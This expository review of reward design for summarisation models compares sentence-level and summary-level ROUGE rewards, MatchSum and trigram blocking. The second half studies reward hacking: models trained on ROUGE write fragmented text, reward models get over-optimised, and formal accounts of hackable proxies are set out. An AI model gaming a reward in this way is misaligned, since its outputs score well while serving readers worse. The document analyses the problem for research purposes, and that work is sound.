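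Shaping rewards that are not potential-based can influence learning more strongly, but they are not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Wang and colleagues had language models write reward functions for small grid worlds, then revise them after short training runs. In one task, where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6%. In another, where it has to cross a gap in a strip of lava, success fell from 64.4% to 54.4%, although results varied widely between runs. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) state in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* that maximising rewards on a language model's intermediate steps is sure to maximise the final outcome only if, at every point, all the actions those rewards rank highest are also best for that outcome.

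## How much sentence-level rewards cost in ROUGE

Apart from the discount and the stop bonus, Bae and colleagues' shaped rewards add up to the score of the finished summary. Comparing them with Chen and Bansal's sentence-level rewards therefore gives an estimate of how much the mismatch between sentence-level rewards and summary-level metrics lowers ROUGE. The drop is more than three ROUGE-1 points for the best summaries that a search can find with access to the reference, and between almost zero and about a third of a point for trained models.

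### The best possible selections

Bae and colleagues passed every sentence of the CNN/Daily Mail articles through their trained rewriter, then searched the rewritten sentences for the best selection in three ways. Sentence matching takes the sentence with the highest ROUGE-L score for each reference sentence, which is the selection that Chen and Bansal's reward favours. Greedy search repeatedly adds the sentence that most improves the whole summary. Combination search compares all sets of up to five sentences and keeps the set with the highest summary-level ROUGE-L.

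| Search | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence matching | 52.09 | 28.13 |
| Greedy search | 55.27 | 29.24 |
| Combination search | 55.51 | 29.33 |

Sentence matching scores 3.4 points lower than combination search on ROUGE-1 and 1.2 points lower on ROUGE-2. Greedy search scores within a quarter of a point of combination search on both, although the limit of five sentences may lower combination search's scores slightly.

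The paper treats these scores as upper bounds for the corresponding training methods. The 52.09 for sentence-level rewards is not a strict bound, because it is the summary-level score of the selection with the highest sentence-level reward. A model with a slightly lower reward could still produce a summary that scores higher at the summary level.

### One model, two rewards

Bae and colleagues then trained the same model with each reward. The table also includes their results before reinforcement learning. Reranking is Chen and Bansal's final step for reducing repetition.

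| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 40.14 | 17.87 | 37.83 |
| Sentence-level reward | 40.82 | 18.63 | 38.41 |
| Whole-summary reward | 40.85 | 18.77 | 38.44 |
| Likelihood only, with reranking | 40.71 | 17.92 | 38.51 |
| Sentence-level reward, with reranking | 41.58 | 18.72 | 39.31 |
| Whole-summary reward, with reranking | 41.90 | 19.08 | 39.64 |

The whole-summary reward scores higher than the sentence-level reward on ROUGE-L, by 0.03 points without reranking and 0.33 points with it. The sentence-level reward still provides most of the gain from reinforcement learning. Without reranking, it improves ROUGE-L by 0.58 points, compared with 0.61 for the whole-summary reward. With reranking, the gains are 0.80 and 1.13 points.

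The paper reports no repeated runs or significance tests, so it is hard to say whether even the larger difference is real. The whole-summary system without reranking scores 38.44 on ROUGE-L in the reward comparison, but what appears to be the same system scores 38.51 in the main results. This unexplained 0.07-point gap is more than twice the 0.03-point difference between the rewards.

The differences with reranking are more convincing, because they are between 0.32 and 0.36 points on all three measures. But the three measures score the same summaries, so they are not independent evidence. Chen and Bansal tested their own results with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test set to estimate how much a difference depends on the particular articles in it. A similar test might well have found the 0.33-point difference significant, but it would not have shown whether training again with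 a different random seed would give the same result.

Reranking widens the gap, adding 0.90 ROUGE-L points to the model trained on sentence-level rewards and 1.20 to the one trained on whole-summary rewards. This is also odd, because reranking removes repetition, so it should help the first model more if the main fault of sentence-level rewards is that they don't penalize repetition. The whole-summary reward may lead the extractor to pick sentences with more distinct content, which the rewriter can separate more cleanly. With only one run of each model, chance is an equally good explanation.

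### Why three points become a fraction of one

The searches use the reference summary, which is not available to the extractor. Even the sentence-matching selection scores 11 ROUGE-1 points higher than either trained model without reranking, so most of the models' shortfall comes from failing to predict which facts the reference will contain, a problem that neither reward solves.

One of the paper's sample outputs illustrates this. The source article reports that a SkyWest flight made an emergency landing after a passenger lost consciousness. The three-sentence reference covers a withdrawn report of a pressurization problem, the passenger, and the plane's descent of 28,000 feet in three minutes. The best system, which used the whole-summary reward and reranking, wrote five sentences. Two cover the pressurization report and the descent. The other three say that the flight landed in New York,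 that the passenger received medical attention, and that the airline expected to put 75 passengers on another aircraft.

The summary's five sentences don't repeat each other, and together they score 46.9 on ROUGE-1 (counting "28,000" as one word). The two well-matched sentences alone would score 74.3. A whole-summary reward penalises the three extra sentences during training, but on a new article the extractor has to predict, without access to the reference, whether it omits those facts.

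Both models also seem to have started from an extractor trained on greedy-search labels, so even the model with sentence-level rewards had already learned from labels chosen for the extract as a whole. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the extractor gently, with a learning rate one fifth of the highest rate used in the earlier training. The extractor can also consider its earlier picks when it chooses the next sentence, so it can keep avoiding overlap even when the reward does not penalize overlap.

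The rewards may also be more alike than their names suggest, because Chen and Bansal's original design gives the whole summary's ROUGE-1 score as the reward for stopping, and Bae and colleagues do not say whether their sentence-level version keeps this reward. Some of the improvement may not depend on what the reward measures, since translation models have improved with reinforcement learning even when the reward was constant.

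### Results beyond the direct comparison

The paper's other experiments show that the complete system works well but provide little evidence about the choice of reward. On a set of New York Times articles, reinforcement learning with the whole-summary reward raised ROUGE-1 recall from 44.41 to 46.63 and ROUGE-L recall from 41.40 to 43.38. These are the paper's largest gains from reinforcement learning, but it doesn't include a run with a sentence-level reward on the same articles. On DUC-2002, the system scored 43.39 on ROUGE-1 against 39.46 for Chen and Bansal's, but the two systems differ in their encoders as well as their rewards.

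The human evaluation has the same limitation. For each of 20 CNN/Daily Mail articles, three people ranked summaries from the final system, Chen and Bansal's system and BERTSUM, an extractive summariser based on BERT. A summary got two points for first place and one for second.

| System | Relevance | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Bansal | 56 | 59 |
| BERTSUM | 58 | 60 |
| Bae and colleagues, with reranking | 66 | 61 |

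Random rankings would give each system 60 points on average. If the 60 rankings were independent, a given system would reach 66 or more by chance about one time in five. Even a clear result would have compared three different systems, none of which is the final system with only its reward changed.

### How often the best extract is a pearl-summary

Zhong and colleagues measured the mismatch between sentence-level and summary-level scores in six datasets by scoring extracts directly, without a rewriter or trained policy. They counted how often the extract with the highest summary-level score for a document was a pearl-summary, meaning that another extract had a higher mean sentence score but a lower summary-level score.

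The candidates for each document were all extracts of a fixed size drawn from the ten sentences with the highest individual scores. On CNN/Daily Mail, the size was three sentences, which gives 120 candidates per article. There, 81.1% of the best summaries were pearl-summaries, meaning that another candidate had a higher mean sentence score, so ranking by that score would miss them.

That figure measures how often the two scores disagree, but a disagreement may make little difference to ROUGE. The best summary counts as a pearl-summary if just one of its 119 rivals has a higher sentence-level score, even if that rival's summary-level score is only a tenth of a point lower. Zhong and colleagues therefore also estimated the potential gain from choosing by summary-level score. It was largest on CNN/Daily Mail, at 4.7 points on the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

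The formula for this gain needs some interpretation. As written, it subtracts the highest mean sentence score of any candidate from the highest summary-level score of any candidate. The two scores are on different scales, because a single sentence can cover only part of the reference, so even an excellent choice scores low. In the chikungunya article, the best extract scores 59.3 as a summary, and the highest mean sentence score is 37.1. The difference is 22.2 points, most of which does not come from choosing the wrong extract.

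The sensible way to calculate the potential gain is to take the extract with the highest mean sentence score, score it as a summary, and subtract the result from the best summary-level score. For the chikungunya article, this gives 59.3 minus 54.2, or 5.1 points. An average of 4.7 is plausible on this reading but surprisingly low on the literal one. This calculation also fits the rest of the analysis, where Zhong and colleagues take their model's improvement, which is the difference between two summary-level scores, and divide it by the potential gain.

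The potential gain was high for CNN/Daily Mail and the how-to guides in WikiHow, where reference summaries average about 60 tokens. It was smaller for Reddit posts and XSum, with references of under 30 tokens, and for the medical papers in PubMed and the groups of news articles in Multi-News, with references of over 200. Zhong and colleagues explain that combining sentences well adds little when summaries are short, and that the sentences in long summaries overlap heavily whichever ones a system picks.

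The small gain on Multi-News may also be due to the small candidate pool, perhaps more than to the length of the summaries. Each candidate extract has nine sentences chosen from a pool of ten, so any two share at least eight sentences and their scores cannot differ much.

### MatchSum

Zhong and colleagues built MatchSum to capture some of this potential by choosing among complete extracts. A BERT-based extractor first scores each sentence of an article separately and keeps the best five. MatchSum then forms all 20 extracts of two or three of these sentences and chooses among them with a second BERT network, which compares vectors and learns from ROUGE rankings as SimCLS does.

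On CNN/Daily Mail, the extractor alone scored 42.73 on ROUGE-1 and MatchSum scored 44.22, each averaged over three runs. The 1.49-point gain is much larger than the difference between the two rewards in the rewriting system, but besides changing the level of scoring, MatchSum adds a network and can vary the number of sentences.

Results on Reddit and XSum help separate these effects. When both systems select exactly one sentence, the sentence-level and summary-level scores are identical, so any gain must have another cause.

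| Dataset | Sentences selected | Extractor, ROUGE-1 | MatchSum, ROUGE-1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1 | 21.99 | 22.87 | 0.88 |
| Reddit | 2 | 23.86 | 24.90 | 1.04 |
| XSum | 1 | 22.53 | 23.35 | 0.82 |
| XSum | 2 | 22.86 | 24.48 | 1.62 |

If the additional network helps equally in both settings, judging sentences together can account for only about 0.2 points of the two-sentence gain on Reddit and 0.8 on XSum.

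A breakdown of the CNN/Daily Mail test set supports the same conclusion. Zhong and colleagues ranked each article's candidate summaries by mean sentence score, then divided the articles into five groups by the rank of the best summary. MatchSum improved ROUGE by 0.49 points in the group where the best summary ranked at or near the top, and by 1.57 points in the group where it ranked lowest. The additional gain of about one point would be expected from a system that finds pearl-summaries, and the other half-point is probably a general benefit of the second network.

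MatchSum achieved 64% of the potential gain on XSum, but only 18% on Multi-News and 9% on PubMed, where summaries are longer. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the potential gain becomes harder to achieve as summaries grow longer. MatchSum also had few extracts to choose from when summaries were long. For PubMed, it kept seven sentences and chose six, so it could only decide which one to drop. The best of the seven possible extracts averaged 42.21 on ROUGE-1, 1.16 points above the extractor's 41.05, and MatchSum reached 41.21.

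### Trigram blocking

Trigram blocking is a far simpler way to take earlier sentences into account. It skips any sentence that shares three consecutive words with the summary so far, and it needs no training or reference summary. *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders* (2019) and many other systems use it.

Several papers have measured its effect on otherwise unchanged extractors. *Fine-tune BERT for Extractive Summarization* (2019) and *Stepwise Extractive Summarization and Planning with Structured Transformers* (2020) tested it on CNN/Daily Mail. Zhong and colleagues tested it on four datasets, including PubMed, for which they used only the papers' introductions. Xiao and Carenini (2020), in *Systematically Exploring Redundancy Reduction in Summarizing Long Documents*, applied it to complete scientific papers from PubMed and arXiv.

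| Dataset | Source | ROUGE-1 without blocking | With blocking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | *Fine-tune BERT for Extractive Summarization* | 42.57 | 43.23 | +0.66 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | *Stepwise Extractive Summarization and Planning with Structured Transformers* | 41.55 | 42.70 | +1.15 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Zhong and colleagues | 42.73 | 43.18 | +0.45 |
| WikiHow | Zhong and colleagues | 30.31 | 30.37 | +0.06 |
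| Multi-News | Zhong and colleagues | 45.80 | 44.94 | −0.86 |
| PubMed, introductions | Zhong and colleagues | 41.05 | 38.81 | −2.24 |
| PubMed, complete papers | Xiao and Carenini | 45.18 | 43.33 | −1.85 |
| arXiv, complete papers | Xiao and Carenini | 43.77 | 42.75 | −1.02 |

On news, trigram blocking improves an extractor about as much as reinforcement learning with a whole-summary reward does. Without the rewriter, this training raised the ROUGE-1 score of Bae and colleagues' extractor from 42.29 to 42.76. Adding trigram blocking did not improve their system, perhaps because their extractor already leaves out most of the sentences that the rule would skip.

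On scientific papers, the rule removes too much. Technical terms of three or more words recur in many important sentences and in the reference summaries. Sentences are also longer, averaging 35 words in PubMed papers and 20 in CNN/Daily Mail articles, so two of them are more likely to share three words in a row by chance. Xiao and Carenini found that blocking treated as redundant about 36% of the sentences their basic extractor selected. Without blocking, 94.4% of three-word sequences in the PubMed summaries were unique. Blocking raised this to 98.6%, which made the summaries less repetitive than the human-written references, at 96.0%.

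A more flexible penalty avoids this damage. With P(i) as the extractor's score for sentence i, Xiao and Carenini repeatedly add the sentence with the highest value of

$$\lambda P(i)-(1-\lambda)\max_{j\in S}\text{sim}(i,j)$$

where S is the summary so far and sim measures the similarity of two sentences. They set λ to 0.6. A sentence that resembles one already chosen can still enter the summary if its own score is high enough. ROUGE-1 rose from 45.18 to 45.29 on PubMed and from 43.77 to 43.81 on arXiv, while repetition fell.

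They then trained the extractor by reinforcement learning, with an objective based mainly on the ROUGE score of the whole selection. This brought ROUGE-1 to 45.39 on PubMed and 43.87 on arXiv. When the selection step already controlled repetition, training on the whole-summary score added at most a tenth of a point.

### When the mismatch matters

Kwon and Lee later compared the same two systems, BARTSUM and CoLo, on several datasets. BARTSUM scores sentences separately. CoLo starts from BARTSUM's trained parameters and also learns to rank complete extracts. It uses the same encoder for both tasks, so it does not have MatchSum's advantage of a separate second network.

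| Dataset | Average reference length in tokens | BARTSUM, ROUGE-1 | CoLo, ROUGE-1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 23 | 24.12 | 24.80 | 0.68 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 58 | 43.81 | 44.18 | 0.37 |
| WikiHow | 63 | 30.47 | 32.38 | 1.91 |
| PubMed, introductions | 210 | 41.04 | 41.37 | 0.33 |

The gain on CNN/Daily Mail is about a third of a point, close to the larger difference between the two rewards in the rewriting system. The small gain on PubMed is also doubtful, because ROUGE-2 fell from 15.04 to 14.45.

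WikiHow gains five times as much as CNN/Daily Mail even though their references are almost the same length, so reference length alone does not explain the pattern. WikiHow summaries consist of a guide's subheadings, which are spread evenly through the text. A good extract therefore needs a sentence from each part rather than several high-scoring sentences about the same step. News articles put much of their important content near the beginning, so just the first three sentences make a fairly good summary.

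The more redundant the source, the more plausible duplicates an extractor has to reject. Xiao and Carenini found scientific papers more redundant than news articles, even after adjusting for length, and their redundancy controls made more difference on the more redundant papers. But a redundancy penalty has to allow for necessary repetition. Giving the extractor credit for what each sentence adds is not always enough. When they trained a version to predict how much each sentence would raise the ROUGE-1 score of the summary so far, it scored 44.54 on PubMed, below the basic extractor's 45.18. They suggest that this method becomes less accurate after the first few sentences, and a summary of a scientific paper needs six or seven.

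A sentence-level reward is therefore likely to lower ROUGE most when a summary has to combine several sentences from different parts of a repetitive source and the system scores each sentence in isolation. The loss is much smaller when the extractor has learned from whole-extract labels and takes its earlier selections into account, as in Bae and colleagues' experiment. *LexLattice* (2026), a multilingual summariser that selects paragraphs, tests whether imitating an oracle leaves room for improvement. It first learns to reproduce the selections of the oracle, a search that uses the reference to find high-scoring extracts. A second stage samples four extracts per document and rewards each for its summary-level ROUGE score, with the average of the other three as the baseline.

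## When a higher ROUGE score means a worse summary

Training on the whole summary's ROUGE score makes the reward match the target metric. But ROUGE is only a proxy for what readers want, and a model can raise its ROUGE score while its summaries get worse. This is reward hacking, which means raising a proxy reward without serving the goal behind it.

### Training on ROUGE alone

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to write CNN/Daily Mail summaries word by word. They first used likelihood training, then self-critical training with the ROUGE-L score of the complete summary as the reward. For 100 test articles, five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10.

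| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on the reward alone had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the lowest ratings. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button opens with a fluent sentence but ends in fragments: "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." That summary has a ROUGE-1 score of 50.0, compared with 41.6 for the likelihood-trained model's summary of the same article.

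Because of the F1 formula, adding a fragment can raise a summary's score. At a score of 50, an addition raises ROUGE-1 if more than a quarter of its words are new matches. The final "And" matches the only "and" in the reference, so it raises the score. The summary also implies that Button finished ahead of Nico Rosberg, but in the reference, Lewis Hamilton did. All three names appear in both texts, so ROUGE-1 does not penalise the mistake.

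Paulus and colleagues repaired the model by keeping some likelihood training in the objective:

$$L=\gamma L_{\text{reward}}+(1-\gamma)L_{\text{likelihood}}$$

Here γ is a mixing weight, not a discount factor, and they set it to 0.9984. The likelihood loss has more influence than its weight of 0.0016 suggests, because the reward loss multiplies a summary's log-probability by the difference between two ROUGE scores, which is small. If a sampled summary scores 0.05 higher than the greedy one, its log-probability gets a weight of about 0.05. The likelihood loss also makes human-written text more likely in every update, while the reward loss makes some sampled summaries more likely and others less likely.

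Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, found an even larger drop in readability with a different network. They also tried rewards based on question answering, which don't need a reference summary. They made each question by hiding a name in a sentence of the article, then had a separate model try to recover the name from the summary. One reward measured how well the model's answer overlapped with the hidden name, and another measured the probability it assigned to that name.

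They combined these two scores with ROUGE-L, first with equal weights and then with weights fitted to the ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected. Three English speakers rated summaries of 50 articles.

| Added reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.24 | 17.78 | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 45.62 | 16.30 | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
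| ROUGE-L and question answering, equal weights | 43.36 | 18.06 | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| ROUGE-L and question answering, fitted weights | 42.71 | 17.81 | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

Training on ROUGE-L lowered ROUGE-2, so checking a metric left out of the reward can sometimes reveal reward hacking. This check is unreliable, though, because ROUGE-2 rose in the earlier experiment even as readability fell sharply.

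The mixing weight, γ, may also partly explain the contrast between ROUGE and question answering. Scialom and colleagues set γ to 0.5 for the question-answering rewards and conclude that these rewards do not need likelihood training to keep summaries readable. But in the formula, a γ of 0.5 gives the likelihood loss about 300 times the weight that Paulus and colleagues gave it. The ROUGE run followed Paulus and colleagues' set-up, so likelihood training probably did much less to keep its summaries readable.

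The two question-answering rewards make a fairer comparison because both used a γ of 0.5. Equal weights give ROUGE-L 33% of the total weight, and the fitted weights give it 23%. Readability was 5.94 with equal weights and 6.96 with fitted weights, while relevance hardly differed.

### Comparing summaries of one document

A metric that compares systems well can still be a poor reward. ROUGE ranks summarisation systems fairly reliably when its scores are averaged over many documents, but a reward must distinguish a good summary from a mediocre one of the same document, which is harder.

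*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared ROUGE scores with ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Within a document, the correlation with the ratings was 0.29 for ROUGE-1, 0.26 for ROUGE-2 and 0.27 for ROUGE-L, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The paper counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it ranked among the best two of its five. Only 39% of the summaries classed as good by ROUGE-1 met this standard.

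They then trained a reward model on the ratings. It reads the article and a summary, without the reference, and gives the summary a score r. Training fits the scores to people's preferences between pairs of summaries, using

$$P(\text{summary } i \text{ preferred to } j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%. The correlation within a document rose to 0.51.

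Böhm and colleagues used this model to retrain the extractor in Chen and Bansal's system. They rewarded each sentence by how much adding it changed the summary's learned score. Bae and colleagues use the same kind of difference with ROUGE. ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2, but the average human rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20 on a scale from 1 to 3. Raters preferred the new summary for 75% of 20 articles and the old one for 15%.

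This experiment changed more than the measure of quality. The original reward scored each sentence separately, while the new one scored the summary as it grew. That change alone could explain why the number of summaries with redundant sentences fell from six to two. The new system also stopped when its summary reached 1.2 times the length of the reference, although a summariser would not normally have a reference. The result shows that readers can prefer summaries with lower ROUGE scores, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from learning from ratings.

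A second test compared three extractive systems on 30 articles. Human ratings were 2.52 for a system trained on the learned reward, 2.27 for REFRESH and 1.66 for Chen and Bansal's extractor, the reverse of their order by ROUGE-1. Chen and Bansal's extractor produced the longest summaries, averaging 94.5 tokens against 83.4 and 85.6 for the other two. Böhm and colleagues think this length raised its ROUGE scores.

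Part of the problem is the quality of the reference summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), paid labellers rated the CNN/Daily Mail reference summaries 5.54 out of 7 on average, and the first three sentences of the articles 6.23. Those sentences were about 50% longer than the references, but their estimated score after adjusting for length was still higher, at 5.68.

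To find out why, Stiennon and colleagues read 20 of the references that had lost by three points or more. Thirteen left out a key point, because publishers often write the highlights for people who have already seen the headline. Ten contained information that was not in the article. A system that reproduced the references exactly would therefore get a perfect ROUGE score, but these labellers could still rate it below one that copied the article's first three sentences.

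### Quality against the amount of optimisation

Comparing a model before and after training shows summary quality at only two levels of optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues measured it at more levels by varying how hard they optimised each metric. Their task was to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, and they measured quality by how often labellers preferred a summary to the one written by the post's author.

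The experiment used best-of-N selection, which needs no further training. The model writes N summaries of a post, and only the one that scores highest on a metric is kept. When N is 1, the metric has no influence. A larger N makes it more likely that at least one summary will score highly, whether or not that summary is good. Only the order of the scores matters, so metrics on different scales can be compared fairly.

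Stiennon and colleagues tried values of N up to 2,048, using summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They compared ROUGE with several reward models trained on labellers' choices between pairs of summaries. Selecting by ROUGE improved the summaries at first, but quality peaked at a smaller N than with the reward models, and at a substantially lower level. Beyond that peak, increasing N raised ROUGE but lowered quality.

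ROUGE's agreement with the labellers also depended on which models wrote the summaries. When both summaries came from models trained only by likelihood, the one the labellers preferred had the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. When both came from a model trained on human feedback, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance, though the reward models still agreed with the labellers 62% of the time. A plausible reason is that better summaries differ in ways that word overlap does not capture, so a metric that separates weak systems may be useless for improving a strong one.

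On Reddit posts, reinforcement learning against a reward model produced better summaries with slightly lower ROUGE scores. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a likelihood-trained model ten times the size. Some of the advantage came from length, and adjusting for it lowered the human-feedback models' preference rates by about five percentage points.

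### Over-optimising a learned reward

Reward models have a peak too. In reinforcement learning, Stiennon and colleagues gave each complete summary y of a post x the reward

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and π₀ is the likelihood-trained model it started from. The second term penalises summaries that have become much more probable than they were at the start. Its average, apart from β, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved. A smaller β allows stronger optimisation.

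Light optimisation against an early reward model improved the summaries. With further optimisation, predicted quality kept rising while labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with labellers' preferences. A later version still had a known bias that a summariser could exploit. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

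The KL divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 3.2 for best-of-64 and 6.6 for best-of-2,048, whereas one of the reinforcement-trained policies reached 250. At the same average reward, the two methods gave summaries of similar quality, but reinforcement learning moved the model further from its starting point. KL divergence is therefore a better measure of how much optimisation has occurred within one method than across methods.

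Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the shape of these curves in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge so many outputs would have been expensive, so a large "gold" reward model took their place. Smaller reward models learned from its judgements, and Gao and colleagues optimised a language model against the smaller ones while tracking the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the gold score closely followed

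$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Reward models that were larger or trained on more data allowed more improvement before the decline.

The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance. Doubling the distance in best-of-N takes many more samples, so if quality peaked at best-of-64, it would return to its starting level only at about best-of-890,000. These curves were fitted using a model in place of people, so their shape is more likely to carry over to other tasks than their constants.

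*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence of a similar decline in direct preference optimisation, a newer method that trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The decline can begin before the first pass through the data is complete. Collecting new feedback and retraining the reward model slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last. Further work finds that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods that choose among finished outputs, including best-of-N.

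A reward model that does better on validation tests is not necessarily better to train with. Some recent reward models write out their reasoning before they give a score. Wang and colleagues report that, on validation tests, these models do better than ones that score directly, but that the advantage shrinks and often reverses when another model trains on their scores.

### Which proxies can be hacked

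Joar Skalse and colleagues gave a formal definition in 2022, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be a policy's expected returns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

$$J_1(\pi')>J_1(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi')<J_2(\pi)$$

Moving from π to π′ then improves one score and worsens the other. This happens in the earlier example, where switching from A+C to A+B raises the mean sentence score but lowers the summary-level score.

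Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies can choose actions at random with any probabilities, a pair of scores is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same value. Such pairs are very rare. One example is a reward paired with the same reward plus undiscounted potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the ranking of policies.

The condition is stricter than it sounds, because two scores can rank every summary in the same order and still be hackable. Suppose a model can write three summaries of an article:

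| Summary | ROUGE-1 | Reader rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 1 |
| Y | 44 | 4 |
| Z | 50 | 5 |

A model that always writes summary Y averages 44 on ROUGE-1 and gets an average reader rating of 4. A model that writes X half the time and Z half the time averages 45 on ROUGE-1 and gets an average rating of 3. The second model has a higher ROUGE score but a lower rating, even though ROUGE and the readers rank the three summaries in the same order. For a single article, when two scores both vary across summaries, a model can raise its average on one while lowering its average on the other unless one score equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

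The theorem also holds within any small neighbourhood of stochastic policies. A penalty for moving away from the starting model can limit the damage, but it cannot make a hackable reward unhackable. But hackability means only that a harmful change exists. Training may never produce that change, and the definition does not distinguish a proxy that fails rarely from one that fails all the time.

Researchers usually adopt a proxy because it correlates with the target on the outputs of existing models. Optimising the proxy then produces different outputs, on which the correlation may fail. *Correlated Proxies*, a later paper by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the starting policy had.

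They also prove a lower bound on the change in the true reward. For a model that writes one complete summary per episode, let r be the correlation between proxy and target under the starting policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

$$\text{gain in target}\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\text{gain in proxy}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

Here χ² is the average of (π/π₀ − 1)², the squared relative change in an output's probability, over outputs sampled from the starting policy. The square root is the largest gain that could come from the part of the proxy unrelated to the target, so a real improvement is guaranteed only when the total gain is larger than that.

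The correlations that Böhm and colleagues measured suggest how little optimisation this allows. The linear correlation, which the bound uses, was 0.30 for ROUGE-1 and 0.53 for their learned reward. If these values held for a single model's outputs and the proxy scores followed a bell curve, best-of-2 selection by ROUGE would raise the proxy by 0.56 standard deviations, just above the 0.55 required. Best-of-3 would raise it by 0.85, just below the requirement for best-of-3, so the guarantee would fail. With the learned reward, the guarantee would hold through best-of-5.

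In practice, quality may keep rising well beyond these points, because the bound covers the worst case, in which everything the proxy gets wrong works against the target. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude from the bound that training should penalise the χ² divergence instead of the KL divergence. In their experiments, which included training a language model on human feedback, the χ² penalty reduced reward hacking more effectively than the KL penalty.

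### Rewards in current summarisers

Recent systems often replace ROUGE with a reward for something the summary is supposed to do, such as the topic-coverage reward of Li and colleagues. Two of the researchers checked 200 summaries and found no pattern of repeated topic words, which would be an obvious way to hack this reward. Fewer than 0.2% of outputs were excessively long and repetitive, compared with over 3% for a model trained by likelihood.

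The evidence that topic training improved quality is weaker. GPT-4.1 rated the topic-trained model's summaries above the likelihood-trained model's in most comparisons, even though the topic-trained summaries had lower ROUGE scores. But Li and colleagues treat these ratings as evidence of topic alignment, which is close to what the reward measured, and they did not ask people to rate the summaries.

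Li and colleagues also trained a model using an existing reward model of human preferences. On news articles, this raised ROUGE-1 from 27.2 to 33.1 but lowered ROUGE-2, topic coverage and semantic similarity, so a reward learned from human preferences can transfer badly to a new task. Automatic checks of factual support can also mislead. One that they tried sometimes scored reference summaries below generated summaries that closely followed the source's first paragraph, so training on it might just have taught the model to copy openings.

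Another approach rewards a summary if a second model can use it to reconstruct the source. *SumOne* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents, which need short records of what they have already done during long tasks. The procedure hides about half of an agent's history and gives a frozen model the summary and the remaining text. That model fills in the gaps, and a third model scores how much of the missing content the answer recovers and how much of the answer is correct. GRPO then trains the summariser on this score, minus a penalty for length.

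Zhang and colleagues compared this reward with one in which a language model judges the summary directly. They tested each summariser on web searches, programming tasks and questions about long conversations.

| Summariser | Web search | Programming | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Direct judgement as reward | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Reconstruction as reward | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

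The direct judgement improved the summaries for the two agent tasks but made them less useful for questions about conversations. Most of the harm was to questions that combine several conversations, where the score fell from 0.51 to 0.14. Reconstruction avoided the overall decline but still lowered the score on these questions to 0.41. Doubling the length penalty from its best value also lowered the conversation score, from 0.47 to 0.38, because the summaries left out useful information.

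A third kind of reward measures whether a summary helps with a later task. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to summarise LinkedIn's data on a job seeker. Given the summary and a new job advertisement, a larger, frozen model predicts whether the person will apply. The simplest reward is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

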